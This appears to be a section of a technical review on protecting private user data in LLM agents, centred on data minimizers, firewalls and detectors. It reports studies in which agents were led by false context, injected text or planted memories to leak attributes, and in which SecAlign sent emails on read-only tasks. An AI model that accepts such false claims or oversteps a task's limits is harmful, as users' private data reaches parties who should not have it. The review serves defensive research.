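The per-turn formula applies here too, but no attacker is needed. The size of the problem depends on how consistent the model is. Gemini Ultra's labels hardly changed over repeated runs, so another run would have added very little.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) found much more variation when GPT-5 wrote messages for users. They gave the model all its memories of an invented user and asked it to complete up to 40 tasks, such as applying for a loan. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 disclosed 9.6% of the user's attributes in at least one task where it should have withheld them. With five attempts at each, it disclosed 25.1%. If every attribute had been equally likely to leak each time, five attempts would have exposed about 40%, so some attributes evidently leaked repeatedly while others were fairly safe.

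Replacing the old minimized set with each new one doesn't solve the problem if the old values are still in the agent's conversation history. The designer would also have to remove them from there.

### Pooling the sets of successive tasks

The minimized set can also grow when one agent handles several tasks and remembers all of them. Suppose the user's agent has booked the Lisbon trip, with the minimizer rewriting values to remove unnecessary detail. The user then asks for help with other arrangements, and the minimizer makes the right choice every time.

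| Task | Counterparty | What the minimizer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight and hotel | Travel company | Name, passport number, departure city, free dates, price range |
| Buy travel insurance | Insurer | Name, home address, trip dates, medication list |
| Ask for a corporate rate | Hotel chain | Name, employer |
| Choose day trips | Local guide | Free dates, past trips |
| Move the return flight | Travel company | Name, free dates |

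For the last task, the agent needs only a name, some dates and the existing booking. If it starts with a clean memory, that is all the travel company's agent can get from it. If the agent has kept the earlier sets, it also holds the medication list, the employer and the past trips, the three fields that the original booking didn't need. It also has the street address, which the minimizer had reduced to a city for the travel company.

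The company's agent can now repeat its story about the airline and the medicines, and this time the user's agent has a list to send. In terms of the earlier definition, the most an attacker can obtain is no longer *U*<sub>min</sub> for the current task but the union of the sets for every task so far:

*U*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *U*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *U*<sub>*n*</sub>

After enough varied tasks, this union will contain most of the vault. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls the underlying harm "contextual migration", in which a system moves information it legitimately holds in one context into another with different norms. The paper recommends that systems keep the original restrictions attached to stored information and enforce them, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant. For the Lisbon user, the medication list would carry a note that it was for the insurer only. The program that loads the agent's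 memory would have to enforce that restriction, because an agent that merely reads the note can still be persuaded to ignore it.

Giving each task a fresh agent is simpler, but users lose some of the benefit of memory. In Gupta and colleagues' workplace benchmark, adding private and shared memory improved the completeness of the agents' work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. Under the strictest privacy prompt, it even reduced inappropriate disclosures in messages between agents, from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the information had only moved elsewhere, which a test of messages alone would have missed. When the researchers also counted what the agents gathered and stored, the rate at which information was visible where it shouldn't have been rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

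### Leaks that accumulate across tasks

CIMemories shows how ordinary errors add up, even without an attacker, when a model has access to a pooled store. Its 10 invented users average 147 attributes each, covering subjects such as health, money and legal problems. GPT-5 had improperly disclosed 0.1% of a user's attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks.

Other models leaked more over the full set of tasks. With five attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4 improperly disclosed 44.4% of attributes and Qwen3 32B disclosed 69.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 14.8%, but it included only 43.9% of the information the tasks needed. The models often shared information on the right subject but included too much of it. When writing to a financial aid office, for example, GPT-5 gave most of the necessary financial details but also some unnecessary ones.

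GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to label what was appropriate. To limit the effect of disputed labels, they prompted it to judge as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy and scored only the cases where all three agreed.

Training can slow this accumulation. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same benchmark. After 48 tasks, the original model had improperly disclosed about 26% of attributes, and a version trained with an earlier reinforcement learning method had disclosed about 21%. The paper's training method kept the figure below 5%.

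Hostile users may be able to exploit accumulation. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that answer questions by querying company databases, describes how a series of individually legitimate queries can together reveal something that no single query would. Ordinary access controls may miss this if they check only whether each query is allowed. The paper also warns that, as results pile up in its context, an agent may lose track of its security rules and do something it would have refused earlier in the session. A minimizer that judges each task separately has a similar weakness, since it doesn't consider what the agent already knows.

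### Detecting an attack across turns

If no single message looks suspicious, a detector has to consider the conversation as a whole. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, do this by reading the agent's activations, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Let *a*<sub>*t*</sub> be the activations after turn *t*. The change caused by that turn is

*v*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

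From example conversations, the researchers learn a direction *w* in which the activations tend to move when someone is seeking forbidden information. They then add up the movement in that direction over all the turns so far:

*C*<sub>*t*</sub> = *v*<sub>1</sub> · *w* + *v*<sub>2</sub> · *w* + … + *v*<sub>*t*</sub> · *w*

If *C*<sub>*t*</sub> passes a threshold, the system stops the agent before it replies. A small push at each turn can therefore trigger the filter even if no single push would.

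In conversations from the CMPL insurance scenario, NeuroFilter stopped every attack and almost no honest conversations. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged all the honest conversations. An adapted version of the two-firewall system missed only 2.5% of the attacks but removed so much data that the agent could no longer complete any honest task.

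NeuroFilter detected every CMPL attack within three turns. It needed up to seven turns for attack styles it hadn't seen in training. This should usually be early enough to stop an attacker that builds pressure over 10 to 20 turns, but a reactive attacker may already have succeeded by then.

The test used only 1,600 conversation turns, half of them for training. The filter also has to learn each setting separately. The directions for the insurance and scheduling scenarios were almost unrelated, so a filter trained on insurance claims probably wouldn't help much with the Lisbon booking. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers applied it to a fine-tuned version of the same model. The filter needs access to the model's activations, which a company using someone else's model over the internet normally doesn't have.

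In an air-gapped design, NeuroFilter would monitor the conversational agent and could end a conversation before the attacker had extracted all of the minimized set. The minimizer would still determine the most data the attacker could extract.

### Training against an opponent

Developers can also train the agent to reveal less in each reply. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of loyalty to the user. In its tests, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. An agent needs such facts to negotiate well, so a minimizer can't simply withhold them.

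During training, the agent replies to another language model that plays the opponent and can't see the user's private record. The opponent tries to work out private facts from the reply. A judge then scores *L*, how much of the private information the opponent recovered, with more weight on the more damaging facts. It also scores *U*, how far the reply advanced the user's task. (This *U* is a score, not the vault.) The agent's reward is

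*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*

The agent earns little by refusing everything, because a refusal doesn't advance the task. The score depends on what the opponent can infer, so a reply can lose points for a revealing hint even if it never states the fact.

Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters and improved their task scores by up to 11 points. However, the researchers measured leakage one reply at a time, and the remaining risk can add up over a conversation. Under the simple per-turn formula, cutting *g* from 0.02 to 0.005 would reduce the chance of a leak over 50 turns from 64% to 22%, which is still too high for a medical record.

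*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* proposes a separate instructor model, also trained by reinforcement learning, that gives the agent new privacy advice at each step of the task. This could help with requests that nobody anticipated. But if the instructor bases its advice on a conversation that the counterparty helped to write, a false context could mislead it too.

The opponent in *Loyal Agents* also stayed the same throughout training. Zhang and Yang's confirmation rule almost eliminated leaks, but only until the attacker changed its strategy. An agent trained against one fixed opponent may have similar weaknesses that its training never exposed.

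## Whether a language-model minimizer can itself be persuaded

The minimizer is usually a language model too, so a false context that persuades the agent might also persuade the minimizer. AirGapAgent's results don't rule this out. Gemini Ultra served as both agent and minimizer in the 2024 tests. As an agent with access to all the user's data, it disclosed more than half of the private values after reading a false context. It did much better as the minimizer, but in that role it never read the false context.

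### Susceptibility and exposure

Susceptibility is the chance that a minimizer would release a private field after reading a false context. Exposure is the chance that an adversary can get such a context into the minimizer's prompt. If *s* is the susceptibility and *e* the exposure, the chance that an attack on the minimizer succeeds is

*e* × *s*

An air gap is meant to reduce *e*, the chance that hostile text reaches the minimizer, to zero. It does not change *s*, the chance that the text persuades the minimizer if it gets there. If *s* is 0.6 and hostile text reaches the minimizer in 5% of attacks, about 3% of attacks succeed. If the minimizer reads everything the counterparty writes, 60% succeed.

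No published experiment appears to measure *s* for a data minimizer. Bagdasarian and colleagues kept the attacks out of the minimizer's prompt, and later tests of their design did the same. The nearest evidence comes from language models with similar tasks, such as judging relevance or guarding private data.

### Relevance judges

Search engines increasingly use language models to judge which documents are relevant to a query. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a query and two documents and asked which was more relevant. They then added a short text to the rejected document and asked again. One version of the text ordered the model to choose that document. The other redefined what counted as relevant, which is closer to a false context.

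The table shows how often the added text reversed the model's choice.

| Model | Direct order | Redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, especially to the redefinition, perhaps because small models often fail to apply a new standard. The most important exception for minimizers is Flan-T5, which has an older design in which one part reads the whole input before another writes the answer. It resisted both attacks and still ranked documents well, scoring 0.69 on a ranking-quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for Llama 3.3 70B. When Yin and colleagues attacked every irrelevant document in the pool, Llama's score fell to between 0.07 and 0.30, while Flan-T5's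 barely changed. They suggest that the design explains the resistance, but they didn't test its effect separately from that of the model's training.

*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested subtler changes on older models. Tamber and Lin inserted a random, unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage and asked GPT-4o to rate the passage from 0 to 3. GPT-4o gave the top mark to 53.2% of these passages, and adding a second unrelated sentence didn't lower that share. The rating is defensible because the passage still answers the query, but a minimizer that judges an email the same way would release the fertility appointment along with the number of bedrooms.

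Stuffing irrelevant passages with words from the query almost never led GPT-4o to label them relevant. But *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Scholer, 2025) found that such words strongly influenced the models in a different set of tests, so this weakness seems to vary by model and prompt. The models were also more likely than human judges to call a passage relevant, and a minimizer with that bias would release too much data even without an attack.

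In all these tests, the attacker wrote part of the document being judged. A minimizer judges the user's own records, so the attacker would need to place text in the task description or in one of those records, such as an email in the vault.

### Privacy guards that accept the attacker's story

The experiments in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* come closer to a minimizer's job, because the models had to decide what private data an agent could share. Two of the defences read the conversation: a guard that could block an outgoing message, and an instructor that advised the agent before it acted. The researchers tested both with ordinary requests and then with attacks that an automated search had refined. The attacks used tactics such as false claims of urgency, authority and consent.

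| Defence | Private items withheld, ordinary requests | Private items withheld, refined attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 8.8% |
| Privacy instructions in the agent's prompt | 48.1% | 11.8% |
| Guard on outgoing messages | 47.0% | 19.6% |
| Instructor | 75.9% | 38.1% |

The figures for the guard and the instructor are averages over five models. The search had refined its attacks against only one of them, Qwen3-4B acting as the instructor, yet the attacks also worked on the others. Models with extra safety training resisted the attacks no better than ordinary ones.

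These percentages describe the whole system, so some leaks could have occurred because the agent didn't follow good advice. But the written reasoning of the guard and instructor models shows that they were at least partly responsible. In one case, the attacker asked for a person's event schedule, credit score and home address. Both models identified the credit score and address as sensitive but allowed them anyway. The instructor's written reason was that the event might require the credit score. A persuaded minimizer would make this same mistake, where it identifies data as private but accepts a false reason why the task needs it.

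Training reduced susceptibility but did not eliminate it. After training on conversations in which it had failed, the Qwen3-4B instructor withheld 79.5% of private items under a new round of attacks, up from 32.3%. The same approach raised the guard only from 14.6% to 50.3%, and attackers could get past it with small changes such as asking for an event's title instead of its details.

A filter with a different purpose failed in a similar way. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a language model that removes injected instructions from data before an agent reads it. When the researchers used another model to evolve attacks against the filter, some of the successful injections were worded as necessary steps in the user's task.

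### Detectors and resistance training

A designer might put an injection detector in front of the minimizer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two such classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails arranged in pairs that differed by one clause. One email in each pair contained a claim that the assistant was already authorized to reply, and the other contained either an ordinary request or a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

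The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email with a false authorization than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

Neither classifier had the information needed to tell whether an authorization was false, because both read only the email and not what the user had authorized. A better classifier could learn to spot claims of authorization, but it would also flag the true ones.

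Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist prompt injection. The user had asked only for a summary or a similar read-only task, so the assistant shouldn't have sent any email.

| Model | Sent an email after a neutral request | Sent an email after a false authorization | Sent an email after an ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0% |
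| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 0% |

SecAlign acted without authority far more often than the model it came from, although both resisted every ordinary injection. The false authorization added only three or four percentage points, so the result shows that SecAlign was worse at respecting the limits of a task, but not that it was more easily persuaded by false claims. The researchers suggest that SecAlign was trained on the assumption that an agent should never act on outside content, which conflicted with a system prompt that allowed action when appropriate. Although the comparison covers only one pair of models, it is a reason not to choose a minimizer by how well it resists injections.

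Better training also has a logical limit. Suppose the model has no way to tell whether a claim is true, and let *p* be the probability that it releases a field after reading the claim. If the claim is true and the task needs the field, the model wrongly withholds it with probability 1 − *p*. If the claim is false, the model wrongly releases the field with probability *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

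Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this trade-off for agents. They don't prove that there are always true and false claims an agent can't tell apart, because that depends on what the agent can verify. An air-gapped minimizer decides what to share without reading the claim, so it withholds the medication list even in the rare case where an airline really needs it.

### Filters that work after the counterparty has written

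One can test whether a filter is exposed by keeping the task, the vault and the privacy directive the same, changing what the counterparty writes, and checking whether the filter's input also changes.

A guard that reads the conversation fails this test. So does a guard that reads only the outgoing message, since the agent may repeat the airline story there with no sign that the travel company invented it. Removing the story from the message would help, but which data the agent sends and how it words the message would still depend on what the company had written.

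The guard in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* made a related mistake even with ordinary requests. Because nothing had blocked the agent from receiving the sensitive data, the guard judged it appropriate to pass the data on.

The same test applies to a minimizer that the agent consults at each request. Its decision is now *M*(*t*, *U*, *d*, *q*) instead of *M*(*t*, *U*, *d*), where *q* is the counterparty's question. Replacing the question with the agent's summary of it doesn't restore the isolation, because the summary can include the false reason.

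| Filter | What it reads | How the airline story can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizer, before the conversation | Task, vault and directive | Only through the task or the vault |
| Minimizer, at each request | The same, plus the request | In the request or the agent's summary |
| Guard reading the conversation | Every message | Directly |
| Guard reading outgoing messages only | The agent's draft | When the agent repeats it |

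Exposed filters can still be useful. The instructor, for example, stopped many leaks that the agent alone would have allowed. But an exposed filter's protection depends on *s*, while the isolated minimizer's depends mainly on keeping *e* at zero.

### A narrow question with an explicit policy

One reply to these concerns is that a minimizer has a much easier job than an agent, because it answers yes or no about one field at a time and doesn't have to be helpful to a stranger. A good model with a clear policy may be very hard to mislead.

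The strongest support comes from *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a document, a task and a privacy policy, then had another model try to extract protected details. The 7,852 test cases covered 10 domains and five styles of attack, including questions from an attacker posing as an auditor or clinician with a legitimate need for the information. Leading models withheld more than 99% of the protected details. Across 20 models, privacy scores correlated at 0.75 with scores on a difficult science test.

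This seems to contradict the finding that larger relevance judges are easier to manipulate. A likely explanation is that more capable models follow instructions more closely, whoever wrote them. When the user's policy clearly forbids a disclosure, the model has a firm instruction to weigh against the attacker's claims. A relevance judge has only a general idea of relevance, which an attacker can redefine. A minimizer told, for example, to "share only what the goal needs" falls between the two, because it has an instruction but must judge what the goal needs.

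Zheng and colleagues also wrote their attacks in advance and did not refine them against each model. The good results don't extend to many of the small models that people can run on their own devices, where it would be natural to put a component that reads the whole vault. The weakest of these models disclosed more than half of the protected details. Some other models protected privacy well but shared too little. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, withheld about 98% of protected details but gave the counterparty only about 75% of what the task required.

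Another suggestion is to give the minimizer very little text, so there is less to manipulate. This works if none of the text comes from the adversary, but if some of it does, a short prompt may make the minimizer easier to manipulate. In the ranking tests, attacks succeeded most often on the collection with the shortest documents, which averaged about 50 words. Yin and colleagues suggest that an injected sentence stands out more when there is less text around it.

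Too little context also causes ordinary mistakes, as the domain-only task descriptions did for AirGapAgent. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that the material shown to a language-model judge mattered more than which of three models was used, even though the models' prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the material the answers had to respect, the answers got worse. But showing the judge about a tenth of the source material gave almost all of the benefit. A short prompt may therefore be enough for a minimizer if it contains the right details about the task.

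### Small models trained to minimize

*Minim*, the trained filter for screen contents, separates two judgments that a general-purpose model usually makes together. It gives each element on the screen a sensitivity score and a necessity score, both from 0 to 10. Sensitivity is meant to be independent of the task, while necessity depends on it. Fixed thresholds then decide what happens:

- If necessity is below 1, the filter removes the element.
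- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, it replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is below 5, it keeps the element unchanged.

Training penalizes errors in the necessity score most heavily for elements that are sensitive but unnecessary.

This arrangement could limit the damage from a false context. Suppose the medication list has a sensitivity of 9 and a necessity of 0. If the airline story raised its necessity to 8, the filter would stop removing the list but would still replace the names of the medicines with a placeholder. The attacker would also have to lower the sensitivity score to get the names. However, the filter would also mask the passport number, which is sensitive but really is necessary, so a separate program would have to insert it when the user buys the ticket.

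Nobody has tested whether the scores hold up under attack. The researchers assumed a remote server that follows the rules but collects whatever it receives, and explicitly excluded prompt injection and other active attacks. The filter suppressed more than 99.9% of the security codes, passwords and notifications they planted on the screens, but these were sensitive data for it to remove, and none of the text was meant to deceive it.

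Another of their tests, which is more informative about susceptibility, kept the screen the same and changed the task to casual browsing. The necessity scores of checkout and submit buttons fell substantially, while irrelevant sensitive content stayed hidden. A good minimizer should respond to the task this way, but it also means that an attacker who could rewrite the task description could directly influence the scores. The researchers didn't test a false task that made private data look necessary.

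### Rules and programs

Fixed rules give a model less to decide. In the data firewall from Abdelnabi and colleagues, a model applies rules written before the conversation, so it doesn't need to decide for itself whether a travel company should have medical records. To succeed, a false context would have to make the model misread a rule or apply the wrong one.

But rules don't reliably protect a model that also reads the attacker's messages. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, an automated process refined the agent's privacy instructions into a long list of prohibitions. The agent then withheld 89.0% of private items under attacks the researchers had already found, but only 55.1% after the attacker searched for new ones. The data firewall's model doesn't have this problem because the counterparty's messages never reach it.

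Ordinary programs are the only filters here that can't be persuaded. Abdelnabi and colleagues use such a program to check converted messages, so their security argument doesn't require the language model that converts them to be correct. But a program, like a fixed table of permitted fields, can't decide which sentence an estate agent needs from an email.

### Injection tests on current models

Developers report that newer models resist prompt injection much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6's system card, or safety report. According to the update, the Sol version failed about 0.05% of the time against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, hidden in emails, web pages or other material that an agent reads, succeeded more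 often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the surrounding safeguards. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reported that attackers hijacked a browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. A minimizer built on the same model might not have those safeguards.

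These rates mainly measure how often hidden instructions make an agent do something it shouldn't, not how often a model believes a false statement that, if true, would make a disclosure proper. The two rates can differ within one model, as they did for SecAlign. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card from September 2026, reports that Mythos 5.1 had become more robust against indirect injection. Yet its relative weaknesses in behavioural tests included accepting claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, which is the weakness a false context exploits.

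Newer models have since appeared, including those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures above don't describe the strongest models available. Even if these models had a lower injection rate, that wouldn't measure how they respond to false context.

### An experiment on the minimizer itself

Measuring *s* directly would be fairly easy. Researchers could run a minimizer like AirGapAgent's on vaults in which people had labelled the data each task needs, and break the air gap by adding different texts to the minimizer's prompt.

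| Text added to the prompt | What the released fields would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary selection errors |
| An irrelevant message from the travel company | The effect of extra text |
| A false claim that the airline needs the medication list | The effect of a false context |
| A true statement that the task needs another field | Whether the minimizer can still respond to a real need |

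The difference between the minimizer's responses to the false claim and to the irrelevant message would measure the effect of persuasion. The test also needs the true statement because a minimizer that ignored all new information would look perfectly secure but might be useless when tasks change.

The attacker should be able to refine its claims against the minimizer, since refinement made a large difference in the email experiments. Researchers should also try the same claims on the same model acting as a conversational agent, to see whether the minimizer's narrower job makes it harder to persuade. They could then repeat the test with trained filters such as Minim and with the false text in different places, including the task description and an email in the vault.

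If *s* stayed low even against refined attacks, an occasional failure of isolation would do little harm. If *s* were close to the agent's rate, a single route into the minimizer's prompt could undo most of the protection. The results for guards and instructors suggest that *s* would be that high for models without special training.

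## Which inputs must be kept out of the adversary's reach

An air gap protects the vault only if hostile text can't reach the minimizer by another route. The minimizer reads a task description, the vault and a privacy directive, and a practical system may also give it tool forms or notes from earlier conversations. People other than the user can write to most of these inputs.

### The isolation condition

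Let *a* stand for everything the adversary writes during a run, and *U*<sub>min</sub>(*a*) for the minimized set in that run. For a fixed task description, vault and directive, any two runs that differ only in what the adversary wrote must give the same set:

*U*<sub>min</sub>(*a*) = *U*<sub>min</sub>(*a*′)

A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so for a real minimizer the condition requires each possible minimized set to be equally likely under *a* and *a*′.

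This is noninterference, the property behind AirGapAgent's limit on what a hijack can extract. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it to computer security. Researchers often use it to keep sensitive data from affecting public outputs, but a minimizer needs it to stop untrusted text from affecting a trusted decision.

An agent booking a flight has to send the airline a passport number, so it can't keep every secret from affecting its outputs. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification, and Zdancewic and Myers proposed a weaker property for systems that need it in *Robust Declassification* (2001). Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that under this property the system may release information, but an attacker must not be able to affect what it releases or whether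 it releases anything. Their example is a short program that copies a secret into a public variable if a switch is on. An attacker could control whether the program releases anything by flipping the switch, or what it releases by replacing the secret with a different one.

Both attacks have counterparts in the Lisbon booking. The task description works like the switch because it determines whether the medication list looks relevant. The vault supplies the content. If an attacker can get the medicines copied into a calendar entry, a minimizer that releases the whole calendar will release them too, with no change to the minimizer's decisions.

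A robust system is much easier to check. An attacker who intervenes learns no more than one who only watches, so designers can examine what the system releases when nobody attacks instead of imagining every possible attack. AirGapAgent's minimizer is robust under its paper's assumptions, but the complete system isn't, because the counterparty can still influence what the conversational agent says.

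The timing of releases matters as well. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes robust declassification as preventing an attacker from influencing the timing or content of a release. A counterparty that can make the minimizer run again therefore has some influence over releases, even if the minimizer never reads the counterparty's messages.

The condition above also leaves something out. It holds the task, the vault and the directive fixed, but an adversary who has emailed the user has already changed the vault. A stronger version lets all three depend on what the adversary wrote:

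*M*(*t*(*a*), *U*(*a*), *d*(*a*)) = *M*(*t*(*a*′), *U*(*a*′), *d*(*a*′))

The adversary's email may enter or leave the minimized set, so the equality should cover only records that the adversary didn't write. AirGapAgent satisfies the first version by construction, but it satisfies the second only if the adversary hasn't tampered with its inputs.

### The task description

Bagdasarian and colleagues treat the task description as trusted because the user provides it before the agent contacts the third party. That is reasonable when the minimizer reads the user's request exactly as typed.

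An agent might instead write the description itself. Suppose it searches for hotels in Lisbon before writing a brief for the minimizer. If one hotel's page claimed that guests must file a health declaration, the agent might include completing that declaration in the brief. The minimizer would then release the medication list, which would be the correct decision given the brief. The hotel's page would have influenced the minimizer without its text ever entering the prompt. A user can cause the same problem by pasting a company's email into the request.

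The evidence on this route is indirect. AirGapAgent protected much less data when its task description named only a domain, even against plain questions. Its data selection depends heavily on a few words, and an adversary who could choose those words would probably do more damage than an accidental omission.

The simplest remedy is to run the minimizer on the user's own words before the agent reads anything from outside. This doesn't work for every task. If the user wants "the hotel Ana suggested in her email", the system has to read the email to know what the task is.

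For such cases, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests letting only narrow values through. A model may propose a value after reading untrusted text, but the system still treats that value as something an attacker could have written. Before the value can pass, ordinary trusted code must put it into a standard form, check it and assign it to one particular field. A time interval or an approval reference can pass this way, but a free-text explanation can't. In the Lisbon booking, the code could accept a hotel's identifier and two dates from Ana's email, but it would have no field for a sentence about medicines.

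In security research, "endorsement" means treating an untrusted value as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads an email and assigns it one of a fixed set of categories. With *n* categories, the sender can influence the result by at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and can't insert text of their own.

Counting the bits an attacker controls can be misleading for a minimizer, however. A choice among eight kinds of task gives the attacker only three bits, but if one of the eight is buying travel insurance, choosing it could release the medication list. It is safer to take the kind of task from the user and let outside documents supply only details such as dates.

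### Records that other people wrote

The vault is harder to protect because so much of it comes from outside. Bagdasarian and colleagues define it to include emails, documents and calendars, and anyone who knows an address can send an email or a calendar invitation. Abdelnabi and colleagues also assume that the user's stored data is vetted and trusted. They exclude poisoned data and hidden instructions in retrieved documents from their threat model, and note that systems facing these problems would need defences beyond the two firewalls.

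AirGapAgent happens to approve fields by name alone, so hostile text inside a value can't influence which fields it approves. The copying step is more exposed because its prompt contains every value in the vault. A hostile calendar invitation could contain an instruction to copy the medication list as well. An ordinary program could do the copying instead, since the fields have already been approved, and this would prevent the attack. But this only works for named fields. A minimizer that has to pick relevant emails out of an inbox must read them, including any hostile text in them.

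The dual firewall has a similar weakness. Its data firewall is a language model that rewrites whatever the assistant has looked up, so a hostile email among the results could contain a false version of the firewall's rules. The damage should stay within that batch of results, because the firewall receives nothing else.

The counterparty can also affect which records the firewall receives, because the assistant decides what to look up after reading the travel company's converted messages. The assistant's query can't loosen the rules. But a permitted question about dietary requirements could lead the assistant to fetch health records it otherwise wouldn't have, and only the rules would then protect them.

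Most experiments on stored text measure what an agent does rather than what a filter selects. The ranking tests come closest to measuring selection, because adding text to a document often reversed a model's judgment of that document's relevance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured actions in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o.

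Saved memories are especially worrying because they outlast the conversation that produced them. *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns the security of agents' persistent memory, cites work on attacks such as MemoryGraft and Zombie Agents, in which planted text gives an attacker lasting control. An attack on a minimizer could be subtler. During one booking, the travel company's agent could mention that this traveller's airline always needs a list of medicines, and the user's agent could save that as a fact about the user. At the next booking, the minimizer would find it in the vault among the user's own records. No one appears to have measured how often a planted memory like this would change a minimizer's selection.

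A designer has several ways to reduce the risk, and they work best together.

The system can record who could have written each item. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, a label can list these possible writers, and anything derived from two items takes the writers of both. If the user and the travel company both contributed to a note, every summary of it counts as partly the company's text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* applies the same principle to copying, so a saved memory that repeats the company's claim would still count as the company's.

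The minimizer can also judge each record in a separate model call, with no other record in the prompt. A hostile email could then influence only its own release, not whether the medication list is released. This satisfies the condition for every record the adversary didn't write. But it requires many more model calls, and the minimizer loses information that only makes sense across several records. The method also fails when one record has several authors. An email thread may contain the user's medical details and a reply in which the attacker argues that the whole thread is needed. The system would have to split the thread by author first, and forged quotations make that difficult.

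Finally, a record can change after the minimizer has approved it, as when a sender edits an invitation. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each permission to release data valid for only one use, and only for a particular recipient, the exact content and the versions of the sources. If the invitation changes, the permission no longer applies.

### Directives and learned rules

AirGapAgent assumes that the adversary can't change the privacy directive. This assumption fits well when a developer writes the directive into a fixed prompt, but not when the agent assembles it from saved preferences, because someone may have manipulated the agent into saving one. For example, the agent may have been led to record that the user "is happy to share details with travel companies".

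The dual firewall depends more on its history, because it learned its rules from past conversations, and counterparties wrote half of each one. The researchers built the message protocol only from conversations with an honest outside agent, but in a real deployment, somebody has to decide which companies were honest. A company that routinely asks for medical histories without seeming hostile could get a medical history field added to the protocol months before it deals with the user it wants to exploit.

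No test of the firewalls used deliberately poisoned logs, but one result suggests how much a few conversations can matter. Abdelnabi and colleagues rebuilt the rules from less data and tested them against 12 privacy attacks and 12 security attacks.

| Rules learned from | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Two users' conversations | 0% | 0% |
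| One user's conversations | 8.3% | 0% |
| A quarter of the original conversations | 0% | 8.3% |

In this test, a single attack accounts for 8.3%. Good rules evidently don't require much data, which is convenient for developers. But this may also mean that a few bad conversations could do real harm, especially since the model refined its rules one conversation at a time.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest drawing examples from pilot programmes, early users' logs and customer-service transcripts, all of which they consider noisy. They recommend testing the rules on separate data and having people review them. For isolation, the important precaution is to finish that review before the rules take effect and to check most carefully any change that permits something new. Wrongly allowing a field may go unnoticed, whereas wrongly blocking one usually causes a visible failure.

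### Forms that ask for too much

A minimizer can better choose what to share if it knows what a booking form asks for, but the travel company writes the form. If the company marks "current medications" as required, it has made a false claim about the task without sending any persuasive messages.

*ToolMinimize*, the system that rewrites an agent's outgoing tool calls, shows how such a declaration can affect a filter. It gives each call a privacy cost by adding up, for every sensitive item,

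*S* × *E* × *N*

where *S* is the item's sensitivity from 1 to 4, *E* reflects how far the user can trust the recipient, and *N* is 1 if the item is unnecessary and 0 if it is necessary. In the paper's example, an agent checks the weather near a user's oncologist and sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer hospital. The hospital's name scores 4, the street 3 and the postcode 3, for a total cost of 10. The service needs only the city, so the system sends "New York, NY" and the cost falls to zero.

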